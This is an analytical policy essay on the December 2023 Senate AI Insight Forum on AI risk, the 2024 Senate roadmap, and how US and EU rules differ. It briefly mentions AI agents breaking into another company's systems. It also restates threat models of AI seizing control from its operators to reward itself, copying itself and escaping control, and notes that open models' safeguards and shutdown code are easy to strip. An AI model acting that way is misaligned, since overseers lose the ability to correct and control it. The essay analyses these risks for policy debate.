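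3. People can stay in control of something much cleverer than themselves only if they can make it want what they want, and that requires the understanding they lack.
4. Smarter-than-human AI built with anything like the knowledge of 2023 would therefore escape human control, and the most likely result is human extinction.

Bourgon said that an AI could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone, just as humans have wiped out many species without hostility because human goals conflicted with the animals' interests. He also said that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat.

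The argument depends mostly on its third step. Doctors used some drugs safely for decades before anybody knew how they worked, so ignorance alone does not guarantee disaster. The comparison with other species is also imperfect, because those animals did not train humans or choose which ones to keep. Bourgon needed a reason to think that training would give AI systems bad goals.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described three ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Somebody might deliberately tell a powerful system to preserve itself above all else, which he thought should be a crime. Developers also do not know how to give a system goals that reliably include safety limits. Finally, they train models by rewarding good behaviour, so a capable enough system might come to pursue the reward itself and take control from its operators so that it could provide its own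 rewards. He conceded that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers have not yet reproduced in a laboratory. He concluded that catastrophe was a distinct possibility rather than a remote one, which was a weaker claim than Bourgon's but better supported by the evidence he gave.

Bourgon asked for a government office with the power to license frontier AI. Until it existed, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report to the new US AI Safety Institute, which could stop a project in a national security emergency. He also asked Congress to set up a registry of advanced chips recording their owners, locations and purposes. He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Its members might eventually confine frontier chips to a few monitored clusters,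 with no exceptions for governments or armies. Senators were unlikely to accept that last condition, since they spent the ninth forum, later the same day, discussing how to expand the military's use of AI.

### What Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove

Bengio and Russell had told a Senate subcommittee in July that they supported licensing. In December they focused on what a company should have to show to get permission.

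Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training and again before deployment. He compared this to drug regulation, where the company has to produce the evidence. If the government had to find the dangers itself, he argued, companies would have much less reason to pay for safety research. He also proposed an irreversible off-switch that the regulator could trigger. He wanted a regulator, rather than a chief executive, to decide whether a company could publish the weights of a powerful model. He noted that researchers had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

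Bengio again proposed several laboratories to work on defences, as he had in July, and now wanted them to be nonprofits funded by different democracies. That would avoid relying on a single laboratory but add several organisations to the race he was warning about. To address this, he called for strict democratic oversight, with independent academics and other countries represented on the laboratories' boards.

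In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) admitted that "safe" was too vague for a law. He proposed starting with a few "red lines", most of which he had already wanted to enforce through shutdowns or recalls in July. Developers would now have to prove before release that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information relevant to national security or defame real people. He accepted that a system could meet these requirements and still do harm.

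Russell's list includes both catastrophic and common harms. Chatbots in 2023 often invented facts about real people, so no company could have proved that its chatbot would never defame anyone, and the rule would have removed all the leading chatbots from sale. He may have considered that acceptable. His plan for open models was less practical. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. But Russell also wrote that it was "trivially easy" to strip the safeguards from such models, and anyone who can do that could probably delete the shutdown code too.

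### Ng's one in ten million

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, could see no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), he illustrated how small he thought the risk was by multiplying three probabilities for the next hundred years:

- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
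- other leading systems fail to notice it and help stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million per century, or one extinction every billion years on average. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable.

Ng was right to break the danger into steps, because it lets people see where they disagree. But the result depends heavily on the guesses. Raising each of the three figures tenfold, to 1%, 10% and 10%, makes the risk 1 in 10,000, a thousand times greater. The steps are also connected. If one leading system goes wrong because of a flaw in a common training method, its rivals may well have the same flaw. If they then failed to raise the alarm half the time, and Ng's other two figures stayed the same, the risk would be 1 in 200,000, fifty times his result. His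 scenario has only one rogue system, so it omits the gradual handover of decisions to many systems that Bengio also feared.

Ng based the first figure, 1 in 1,000, partly on his view that advanced AI already knew people wanted it to obey the law and avoid harm. Knowing this did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The break-in was far less serious than an attempt to exterminate people, but it makes Ng's estimate look too low.

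Ng wanted governments to regulate applications and leave the technology alone. He compared President Biden's threshold for training compute to regulating electric motors by horsepower, even though a dangerous medical device can run on a large or a small motor. The comparison fails because a more powerful motor doesn't learn to do new things. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, explained that AI systems become predictably smarter when developers make them larger and train them on more data. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped discover that pattern. Regulators can therefore learn more about a model from its training compute than about a motor from its horsepower.

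### Omaar, Haven and Casado

Hodan Omaar, who later criticised the same compute threshold in comments to the Commerce Department, compared the fear of AI to an earlier scare about physics. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she recalled predictions that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought stopping the research would have been wrong. She put her p(doom) for AGI near her estimate for other hypothetical and unproven dangers.

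Physicists had a good answer to the black hole theory, though. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody had a comparable argument about AI smarter than people.

Omaar did not want policymakers to ignore the risk. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to notify if a company built it. She preferred this to a panel like the IPCC because she thought research on AI safety was still too limited to support a meaningful consensus. The plan would have been inexpensive and useful, but it would give warning only once AGI existed, which would be too late in Bourgon's view.

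Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, objected to the emphasis on doomsday. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023), she called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and wrote that no empirical evidence justified making them Congress's main concern. She wanted laws against harms that had already happened, such as racial bias in medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. She also asked whose values an "aligned" AI would follow, since a system can do exactly what its developer intends and still be bad for everyone else. Bengio also called this problem the second of the two core challenges. Haven went further and wanted Congress to make developers consult the communities their systems affect.

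Haven's proposals would have done more about catastrophe than her rhetoric suggests. She asked for compulsory testing, evaluation and reporting, including tests before deployment, and for the option of not using a system that fails. She noted that researchers had learned about AI's potential to help with chemical and biological weapons by testing for it. Her own tests could therefore detect at least some of the threats she called unfalsifiable. She also called a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure a thought experiment, but by June 2026 President Trump had ordered classified tests of how well AI models could hack.

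Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended open-source AI in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). He argued that people find and fix flaws in open software faster because thousands of them are looking. This works for ordinary code, which a programmer can read, but a model consists mostly of billions of numbers. Casado told the Senate that recent advances had "now solved this problem" of AI being a black box, but they had not. In his statement for the same forum, Kaplan called understanding the inner workings of neural networks "a very difficult problem" on which researchers had made some progress.

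### The evidence on biological weapons

The forum's best evidence came from Rocco Casagrande, whose company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing leading language models since February. This was probably the work that Dario Amodei had described to senators in July. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) reported that his team had asked the models several dozen questions about biological weapons, each at least ten times. The models made many mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least once. Versions that simulated the models of several months to a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that if his team had run the study a year earlier, they would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

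A language model can know a lot without helping an attacker more than a library would. RAND, a research organisation, tested this with Gryphon's help by asking similar teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational part of the plan, but not on the science. Casagrande warned that there were too few teams to draw a firm conclusion.

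Alexander Titus, a biotechnology specialist at the University of Southern California, wanted this kind of comparison. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (Titus, 2023), he said that to his knowledge nobody had yet measured how much AI added to the risk from information already on the internet. He thought a false alarm could also do harm, because excessive restrictions might delay new medicines and food production, and people would die as a result. Ng was more dismissive, and compared AI's advice on bioweapons to its advice on winning an Olympic medal.

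Casagrande and Titus agreed that researchers should run larger experiments next. Neither could say in 2023 how much danger AI was adding, and the UN's scientific panel could not say in July 2026 either.

### Facts and the burden of proof

Some of the disagreements at the forum were about facts. The guests differed on how soon AGI might arrive, how well anyone understood the models, and whether a misaligned system could beat the safeguards against it. Research could in principle narrow all of these differences.

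Participants disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Bengio and Russell wanted developers to show that their systems were safe. Ng answered that this meant "proving a negative", and that he could no more prove AI harmless than prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill everyone. Haven thought the people predicting catastrophe should provide the evidence. Even people who agreed on a p(doom) of 1% could disagree about whether that risk justified halting or restricting a useful technology.

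Ng's objection is stronger against Russell, who wanted "absolute certainty" that AGI would remain safe, than against Bengio, who asked only for scientific evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe" and accepted that no guarantee could be perfect. Regulators already demand similar evidence from drug companies. Haven's approach faces the "evidence dilemma" that the UN's scientific panel later described, because proof of a catastrophe may come too late.

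Each side also questioned the other's motives. Ng said that large companies exaggerated the danger to burden their competitors with rules, and that nonprofits did so to raise money. Russell told Miller that the people who gave a p(doom) of zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Both may have been partly right, but neither claim is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Kaplan described Anthropic's own policy, which uses a scale of safety levels loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As a model's potential for catastrophe grows, the company must meet stricter standards, and it must pause training if its safety measures fall behind. Under this approach, the developer doesn't have to prove that a weak model is harmless, but must justify continuing once tests find dangerous abilities. Kaplan called such policies a "prototype" for regulation.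 However, Anthropic's policy relied on the company to judge itself, as did the promises that companies made in Seoul the next year.

OpenAI was developing a similar policy. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, said the company's new Preparedness team would track four dangers: persuasion tailored to individuals, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting autonomously. Mądry made no requests of Congress, though in May Altman had asked it to create a licensing agency.

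### Schumer's questions and conclusions

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), which began the day, Schumer recalled the letter calling for a six-month pause and asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen. He wanted to discuss the pros and cons of publishing model weights, the push to build a "digital god", and how advanced systems might interact with little supervision. He asked whether other countries would follow if the United States put limits on AGI. He also requested "specific policy solutions" and new metaphors, since he was tired of hearing AI compared to electricity or nuclear power. The guests had already written their statements, and Ng's repeatedly compared AI to electricity.

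His answers at the end were much more general. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

1. AI is "the ultimate dual-use technology", with both immediate and long-term risks.
2. Competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer, but only if the leading developers become more open.
3. Congress must create and enforce guardrails against a race to the bottom, covering both bias and disinformation and the long-term risks.
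4. Research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk", and the federal government should help make sure that it happens quickly in the United States.

The first point repeats a phrase from his opening remarks. The second is close to Casado's position. Bengio and Russell could hardly have agreed with it as stated, since both had warned that open models made catastrophe more likely, a danger Schumer did not mention.

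The fourth was the most significant. A month earlier, the governments at Bletchley had avoided the word "existential", and now Schumer, the leader of the US Senate, was using it for a risk he wanted to reduce. He endorsed funding research, the remedy that the fewest people in the room would oppose, but not the controls on development that Bourgon and Bengio had proposed. They had proposed controls partly because they feared that AI companies would not wait for alignment to be solved, which Bourgon thought might take generations.

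Schumer left out Bourgon's licensing office, chip registry and international coalition. He also omitted Bengio's off-switch and public laboratories, Russell's red lines, and both professors' demand that developers prove their systems safe. From the sceptics' proposals, he left out Omaar's institute, Ng's plan to have federal agencies estimate the risks, and Haven's compulsory tests. "Guardrails" could have included several of these measures, but he did not say which. He also did not answer his own question about other countries.

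Schumer may have meant to leave the details to others. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that he wanted committees to start writing bills in early 2024. Young told reporters that the Senate needed a way to measure levels of risk between "doomsday" and "not doomsday".

### The roadmap of May 2024

The forum's four hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 31-page list of suggestions for Senate committees. Their largest request was at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and innovation. As Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) point out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, the senators neither proposed nor contemplated a comprehensive law like Europe's.

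The senators named "potential doomsday scenarios" among their original reasons for forming the group, but they listed the eighth forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024), they encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, and to develop a "resilient risk regime" based on what AI systems can do, an approach Ng had argued against. The senators did not say which capabilities should count or what should happen to a model that had them.

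The senators were even more cautious about AGI. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, quote them as saying that people did not agree on what AGI was, so committees should define it and estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be before designing a policy. The December forum had been a chance to start on those questions.

Their boldest proposal about catastrophe, listed under national security, was a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with information about nuclear weapons. They also suggested a framework for export controls on powerful systems, and supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute and for assessing how AI might increase chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That funding included something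 Ng and Casagrande had each wanted.

Business groups were pleased. Richards (2024), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in the roadmap and said the Chamber had long wanted many of them. Civil society groups were mostly scathing. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects responses from critics. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic", and Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer, said the roadmap was more like a treadmill. Most of these critics cared chiefly about discrimination, privacy and corporate power, but Kak and West also wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them, which Bengio and Russell had asked for in December.

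People worried about extinction were unhappy too. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* warned that leaving policy to committees could delay legislation until it was too late, and again asked for licences for the most advanced systems. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that relatively little of the forums' time had been spent on existential risk.

The senators could fairly reply that they had written down what both parties might support. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, thought a comprehensive AI law was unlikely in that Congress whatever the senators wrote. But even the areas of agreement led to little legislation. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 addressed one of the roadmap's smaller concerns by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. By early December 2026, Congress had still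 neither required developers to have their models evaluated before release nor set up the risk regime the senators had recommended.

The work on AGI also moved slowly. On 18 September 2025, sixteen months after the senators asked for a definition, policymakers and experts met at the Capitol to discuss how the government should understand advanced AI and what might signal that AGI was near. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), they were still looking for "no-regrets" steps to prepare for a loss of control.

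## How the American and European responses differed

At the end of December 2023, the United States had an executive order on AI but no AI law. The European Union had agreed on a law that did not yet apply to companies, and Britain had decided to wait before legislating. The table lists the main texts behind these positions. "Partly" under loss of control means that a text covers only models that copy themselves or train other models.

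| Text | Extinction | Loss of control | Weapons misuse | Does it bind anyone? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September | No | Partly | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline, 8 September | No | No | No | No; it proposes a law | A new oversight body, if Congress created one |
| Von der Leyen's Strasbourg speech, 13 September | Yes | No | No | No | Nobody |
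| Sunak's speech, 26 October | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Biden's executive order, 30 October | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: some developers, cluster owners and federal agencies | Commerce Department for the companies' reports |
| G7 code, 30 October | No | Partly | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | No | Yes | Indirectly, through biotechnology | No | Nobody |
| French, German and Italian non-paper, 18 November | No | No | No | No; it proposes compulsory model cards | A governance body, at first without sanctions |
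| AI Act, as the Commission announced it in December | No | No, though the final text does | No, though the final text does | Yes, once in force | AI Office and national authorities |

Officials mentioned extinction only in speeches. Kamala Harris and Chuck Schumer also spoke of "existential" threats or risks, but nobody put the idea into a text for governments or companies to sign or obey. Tact may be part of the reason. Another reason is that legal duties must be checkable, and a developer can test whether a model helps with a pathogen but not whether it will end humanity.

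The politicians who described the worst dangers did not propose the strictest rules, either. Rishi Sunak named all three dangers but wanted no new law, while Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licence in an outline that mentioned none of them.

### Did only Europe make binding rules?

The United States had compulsory rules for the most capable AI models before Europe did. The usual summary, that Europe legislated while America relied on voluntary promises, is right about statutes but misleading about these models. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) gives a scholarly version of this summary, contrasting binding EU rules made in advance with American executive orders, voluntary guidelines and rules for particular sectors.

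The Commerce Department sent out its first compulsory survey in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the two sets of rules were never in force together. For about a year, American developers had a legal duty to report on their largest models, a requirement that had no equivalent in European law.

European governments were also divided. Britain had fewer binding rules for these models than the United States did. Within the EU, Italy, France and Germany wanted codes of conduct, which Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described as voluntary but binding on the companies that signed up. If the three had succeeded, the EU would have had weaker powers over the largest models than the US government had, at least for the first few years. But their proposal would have required a model card for every foundation model, which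 customers could have read, whereas the American reports covered only the very largest models and went to the government.

The EU would require developers to reduce risks, the United States required a few of them to report risks, and Britain asked for their cooperation. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, an early 2024 comparison co-written by an official of the EU's AI Office, describes the EU and US approaches in much the same way. It also identifies what turned out to be the most important difference, that a later president could easily revoke the order, while the Act would create lasting institutions.

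### Three imaginary models

Suppose an American company trains three general-purpose language models, A, B and C, using 5 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP respectively. It sells access to them in the United States, the EU and Britain but keeps the weights private. Suppose also that every rule and proposal from late 2023 is in effect at the same time.

| | A: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | B: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | C: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
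|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Nothing | Nothing | Reports on training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results |
| AI Act, as agreed | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | The same as A, plus evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same as B |
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline | Unclear | A licence | A licence |
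| Non-paper | A model card | A model card | A model card |
| British policy | Nothing | No legal duty; voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute | The same as B |

The order and the Act differ most in how they treat B. Its training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the American threshold of 10²⁶, so its developer would have had many duties under the Act and none under the order, unless it owned a computing cluster large enough to meet the order's separate threshold. In that case, it would have had to report the cluster. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of capacity, could train B in under nine days.

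Under the licensing outline, whether a model needs a license depends on how it compares with GPT-4, the only general-purpose model the Office of Sen. Blumenthal gave as an example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models B and C used more, and Model A used about a quarter as much. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing, so a model like A trained a few years later might well match GPT-4. A regulator would then have had to decide whether "sophisticated" meant trained with as much computing as GPT-4 or as capable as GPT-4.

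Model A's developer could also face the stricter duties in the EU. Under a leaked draft of the deal from 7 December, analysed in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU was presumed to have a high impact, whatever its size. If the company instead published A as a free, open-source model, it would escape most of the paperwork.

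The differences matter most when a test goes badly. Imagine that C's red team finds that the model gives a novice real help with making a pathogen:

- Under the executive order, the company must tell the Commerce Department what it found and what it has done about it. It may then release the model.
- Under the AI Act, it must reduce the risk. The final text lets the Commission fine a company that doesn't, or order it to withdraw the model.
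- Under the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, the regulator could perhaps refuse a licence, but the senators did not say which results would justify a refusal.
- Under the non-paper, the model card should cover the red-teaming. The company faces no penalty at first if it releases the model anyway.
- In Britain, the institute might discover the problem itself, if the company has let it in. It can only ask the company to wait.

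The American rules were stronger in one respect, because a company had to report training that it was still planning, even if it never meant to sell the model. Brookings notes that the AI Act does not cover models used for research and development before they reach the market. If a company kept such a model in its own laboratory to help design its successor, it would have had to report the model to the US government, but the Act might not have applied. This matters for loss of control because a model can copy itself or break into other computers before it is sold.

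### How many real models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. Developers had announced only four by the end of 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The list stops in mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

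It gives a training compute figure for 25 of the 33 models. Of those, 23 fall between the European and American thresholds. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, exceed the American one. Through mid-2025, the tenfold difference between the thresholds decided whether nearly all of the leading models were covered.

These are estimates, because many companies no longer publish the details. For some models, Epoch estimates training compute from scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error could easily put a model on the wrong side of 10²⁵. Regulators would have the same problem without honest reports from developers, so both the order and the Act rely on developers to report their own figures.

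Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80. If the middle projection is roughly right, Biden's threshold, which probably covered no model in 2023, would now cover a few dozen. More models must exceed the EU's lower threshold, and the Commission will eventually have to raise it or supervise a great many models far from the frontier.

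### Why the responses differed

Legal powers explain much of the difference. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives in 2023, and Biden had to work with existing statutes. *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, which Brookings published earlier in 2023, described American agencies adapting to AI without new legal authority. Biden gave the agencies objectives and deadlines directly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) points out that this departs from normal American practice, in which Congress writes the framework and agencies enforce it.

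The EU's treaties let it make detailed rules for what companies sell in the single market but leave national security to the member states, so the European Commission had to write any rules for dangerous models mainly as product rules. An American president who wanted such rules without going through Congress had to present them as national defence measures. These legal powers probably shaped how each side described AI as much as any philosophy did.

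The EU also already had a draft law, and it was lucky with timing. Kutterer explains that under the Commission's original proposal, companies that supplied pre-trained models only had to cooperate with those building products on them. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. The Parliament was slower, so it had another six months to see what the new models could do and to write rules for them. The negotiators could then add a chapter to a law that nearly everyone already wanted to finish.

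The Commission already had a draft when ChatGPT came out, which was probably the most important reason the EU ended 2023 with binding rules for models. If the Commission had started only then, and taken the same 32 months from proposal to agreement, it would have had a deal in mid-2025. In late 2023 it would have been defending an early draft while the EU's three largest economies argued for self-regulation.

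Where the companies were based also mattered. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forecast laxer rules in the United States than in the EU, partly because Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft have more influence over American politics. The forecast was broadly right. All four models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 came from American companies, as did 26 of Epoch's 33 models. But Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress to introduce licensing, so their influence can't be the whole reason Congress didn't do so.

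France and Germany, which defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha, provide better evidence. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large, released less than three months after the December deal, was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that in November Mistral already had a direct interest in defeating the upper tier.

By contrast, Fortune reported that Europe's creative sector lobbied for regulating foundation models, largely because it wanted to know what developers had trained them on. This helps explain why every developer in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. That requirement does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe and has no counterpart in the American reports.

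### Security, product safety and rights

Many accounts also describe the United States as thinking about national security and the EU about safe products and fundamental rights. The rules for the largest models fit this description, since the EU's systemic risks extend beyond the dangers in Biden's definition to include large-scale discrimination and harm to human rights.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order and the AI Act. They linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then identified the terms with the most links and the most influential terms, meaning those linked to other influential terms. In the EU documents, "high risk" had the most links, and "conformity assessment" and "notified body" (an organisation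 that certifies products) were the most influential. In the American documents, "risk" had the most links, and "education", "employment" and "finance" were the most influential.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, while the United States treats it as a system to optimise sector by sector. They attribute the American approach to faith in markets. Weapons and national defence are not among the leading American terms. The term "right" scored slightly higher in the American documents (0.367) than in the European ones (0.306).

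However, the method counts words without considering their legal force. Most of Biden's order concerns ordinary sectors, so a word count will suggest that the government was preoccupied with them, which is accurate for most of the text. But the order's only binding requirements for AI developers, which take up one page, were justified on defence grounds.

They also argue that the two governments use the same words but regulate fundamentally different things, so agreeing on principles won't produce agreement on rules. This is plausible for recruitment software, which the EU certifies and American agencies police under older laws. It's much less convincing for the largest models. Both governments used training compute to identify them, and Brookings found the two aligned on documentation, evaluation and cybersecurity. The governments' disagreement about where to put the threshold and what should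 happen above it is an ordinary policy dispute.

Law professor Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) is the standard statement of the view that the EU puts people and their fundamental rights at the centre of its digital rules. Mei and Sag (2025) reply in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that the EU mostly uses the language of rights to justify rules whose real purpose is to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. They support this with European history and with comparisons of privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation. They argue that Europeans must defend their approach on its results, but don't claim that the American approach is better.

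The AI Act contains evidence for both views. The ban on social scoring and the fundamental rights impact assessment are strong evidence that legislators cared about rights. The rules for general-purpose models look much more like risk management, because they require tests, documents and incident reports but offer very little recourse to people harmed by a model. The United States and Europe were therefore closer in outlook on catastrophic risk than their speeches suggest.

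The American and European approaches have since moved apart. Nizza compared the AI Act with four orders that Trump signed in 2025 and found the European text full of "compliance" and "conformity", and the American ones full of "promote" and "leadership". He left out Biden's order, which he describes as dense and administratively layered, so his results are weak evidence about 2023. Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, also discuss the 2025 split, which they trace to regulatory philosophy, economic structure and geopolitics.

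The difference in legislative powers has lasted longest. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) still finds no comprehensive federal AI statute in the United States, where many of the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that these states' narrower approach may prove more sustainable than the EU's.

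### What the experts asked for and did not get

By the end of 2023 the experts who feared a catastrophe had won several of their smaller requests, including incident reports in the EU, reports on large computing clusters in the United States, and public institutes for testing models in Britain and the United States. Most of the requests they lost would have let a public authority stop a model before release, or even before training. No American or European government had adopted any of the following:

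- **A pause.** No government proposed the six-month halt that the March letter called for, or a moratorium when the companies carried on.
- **Licences for advanced models.** Altman, Bengio and Russell all asked for them. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline came closest.
- **Proof of safety.** Bengio and Russell wanted this before deployment. Under the AI Act a developer must assess and reduce the risks, but it makes the first judgement itself and needs nobody's approval.
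- **Compulsory outside audits before release.** The EU negotiators required adversarial testing, which a company's own staff can do. The outside testing agreed at Bletchley was voluntary.
- **Red lines with automatic penalties.** The nearest equivalent to Russell's compulsory shutdowns is the Commission's power to withdraw a model, which it can choose not to use.
- **Public control over the release of model weights.** Bengio asked for this, but Biden ordered only a consultation.
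- **A fixed share of research money for safety.** Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had asked for at least a third. No government set a quota for companies or for public funders.
- **Public laboratories to defend against rogue AI.** Bengio wanted several, in different democracies. The new institutes in London and Washington could test companies' models, but their job was not to build defensive AI systems.
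- **A register of advanced chips, and an international agreement not to build AI smarter than people until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.** Malo Bourgon asked the Senate forum for both. The American reports on large clusters covered a small part of the first.
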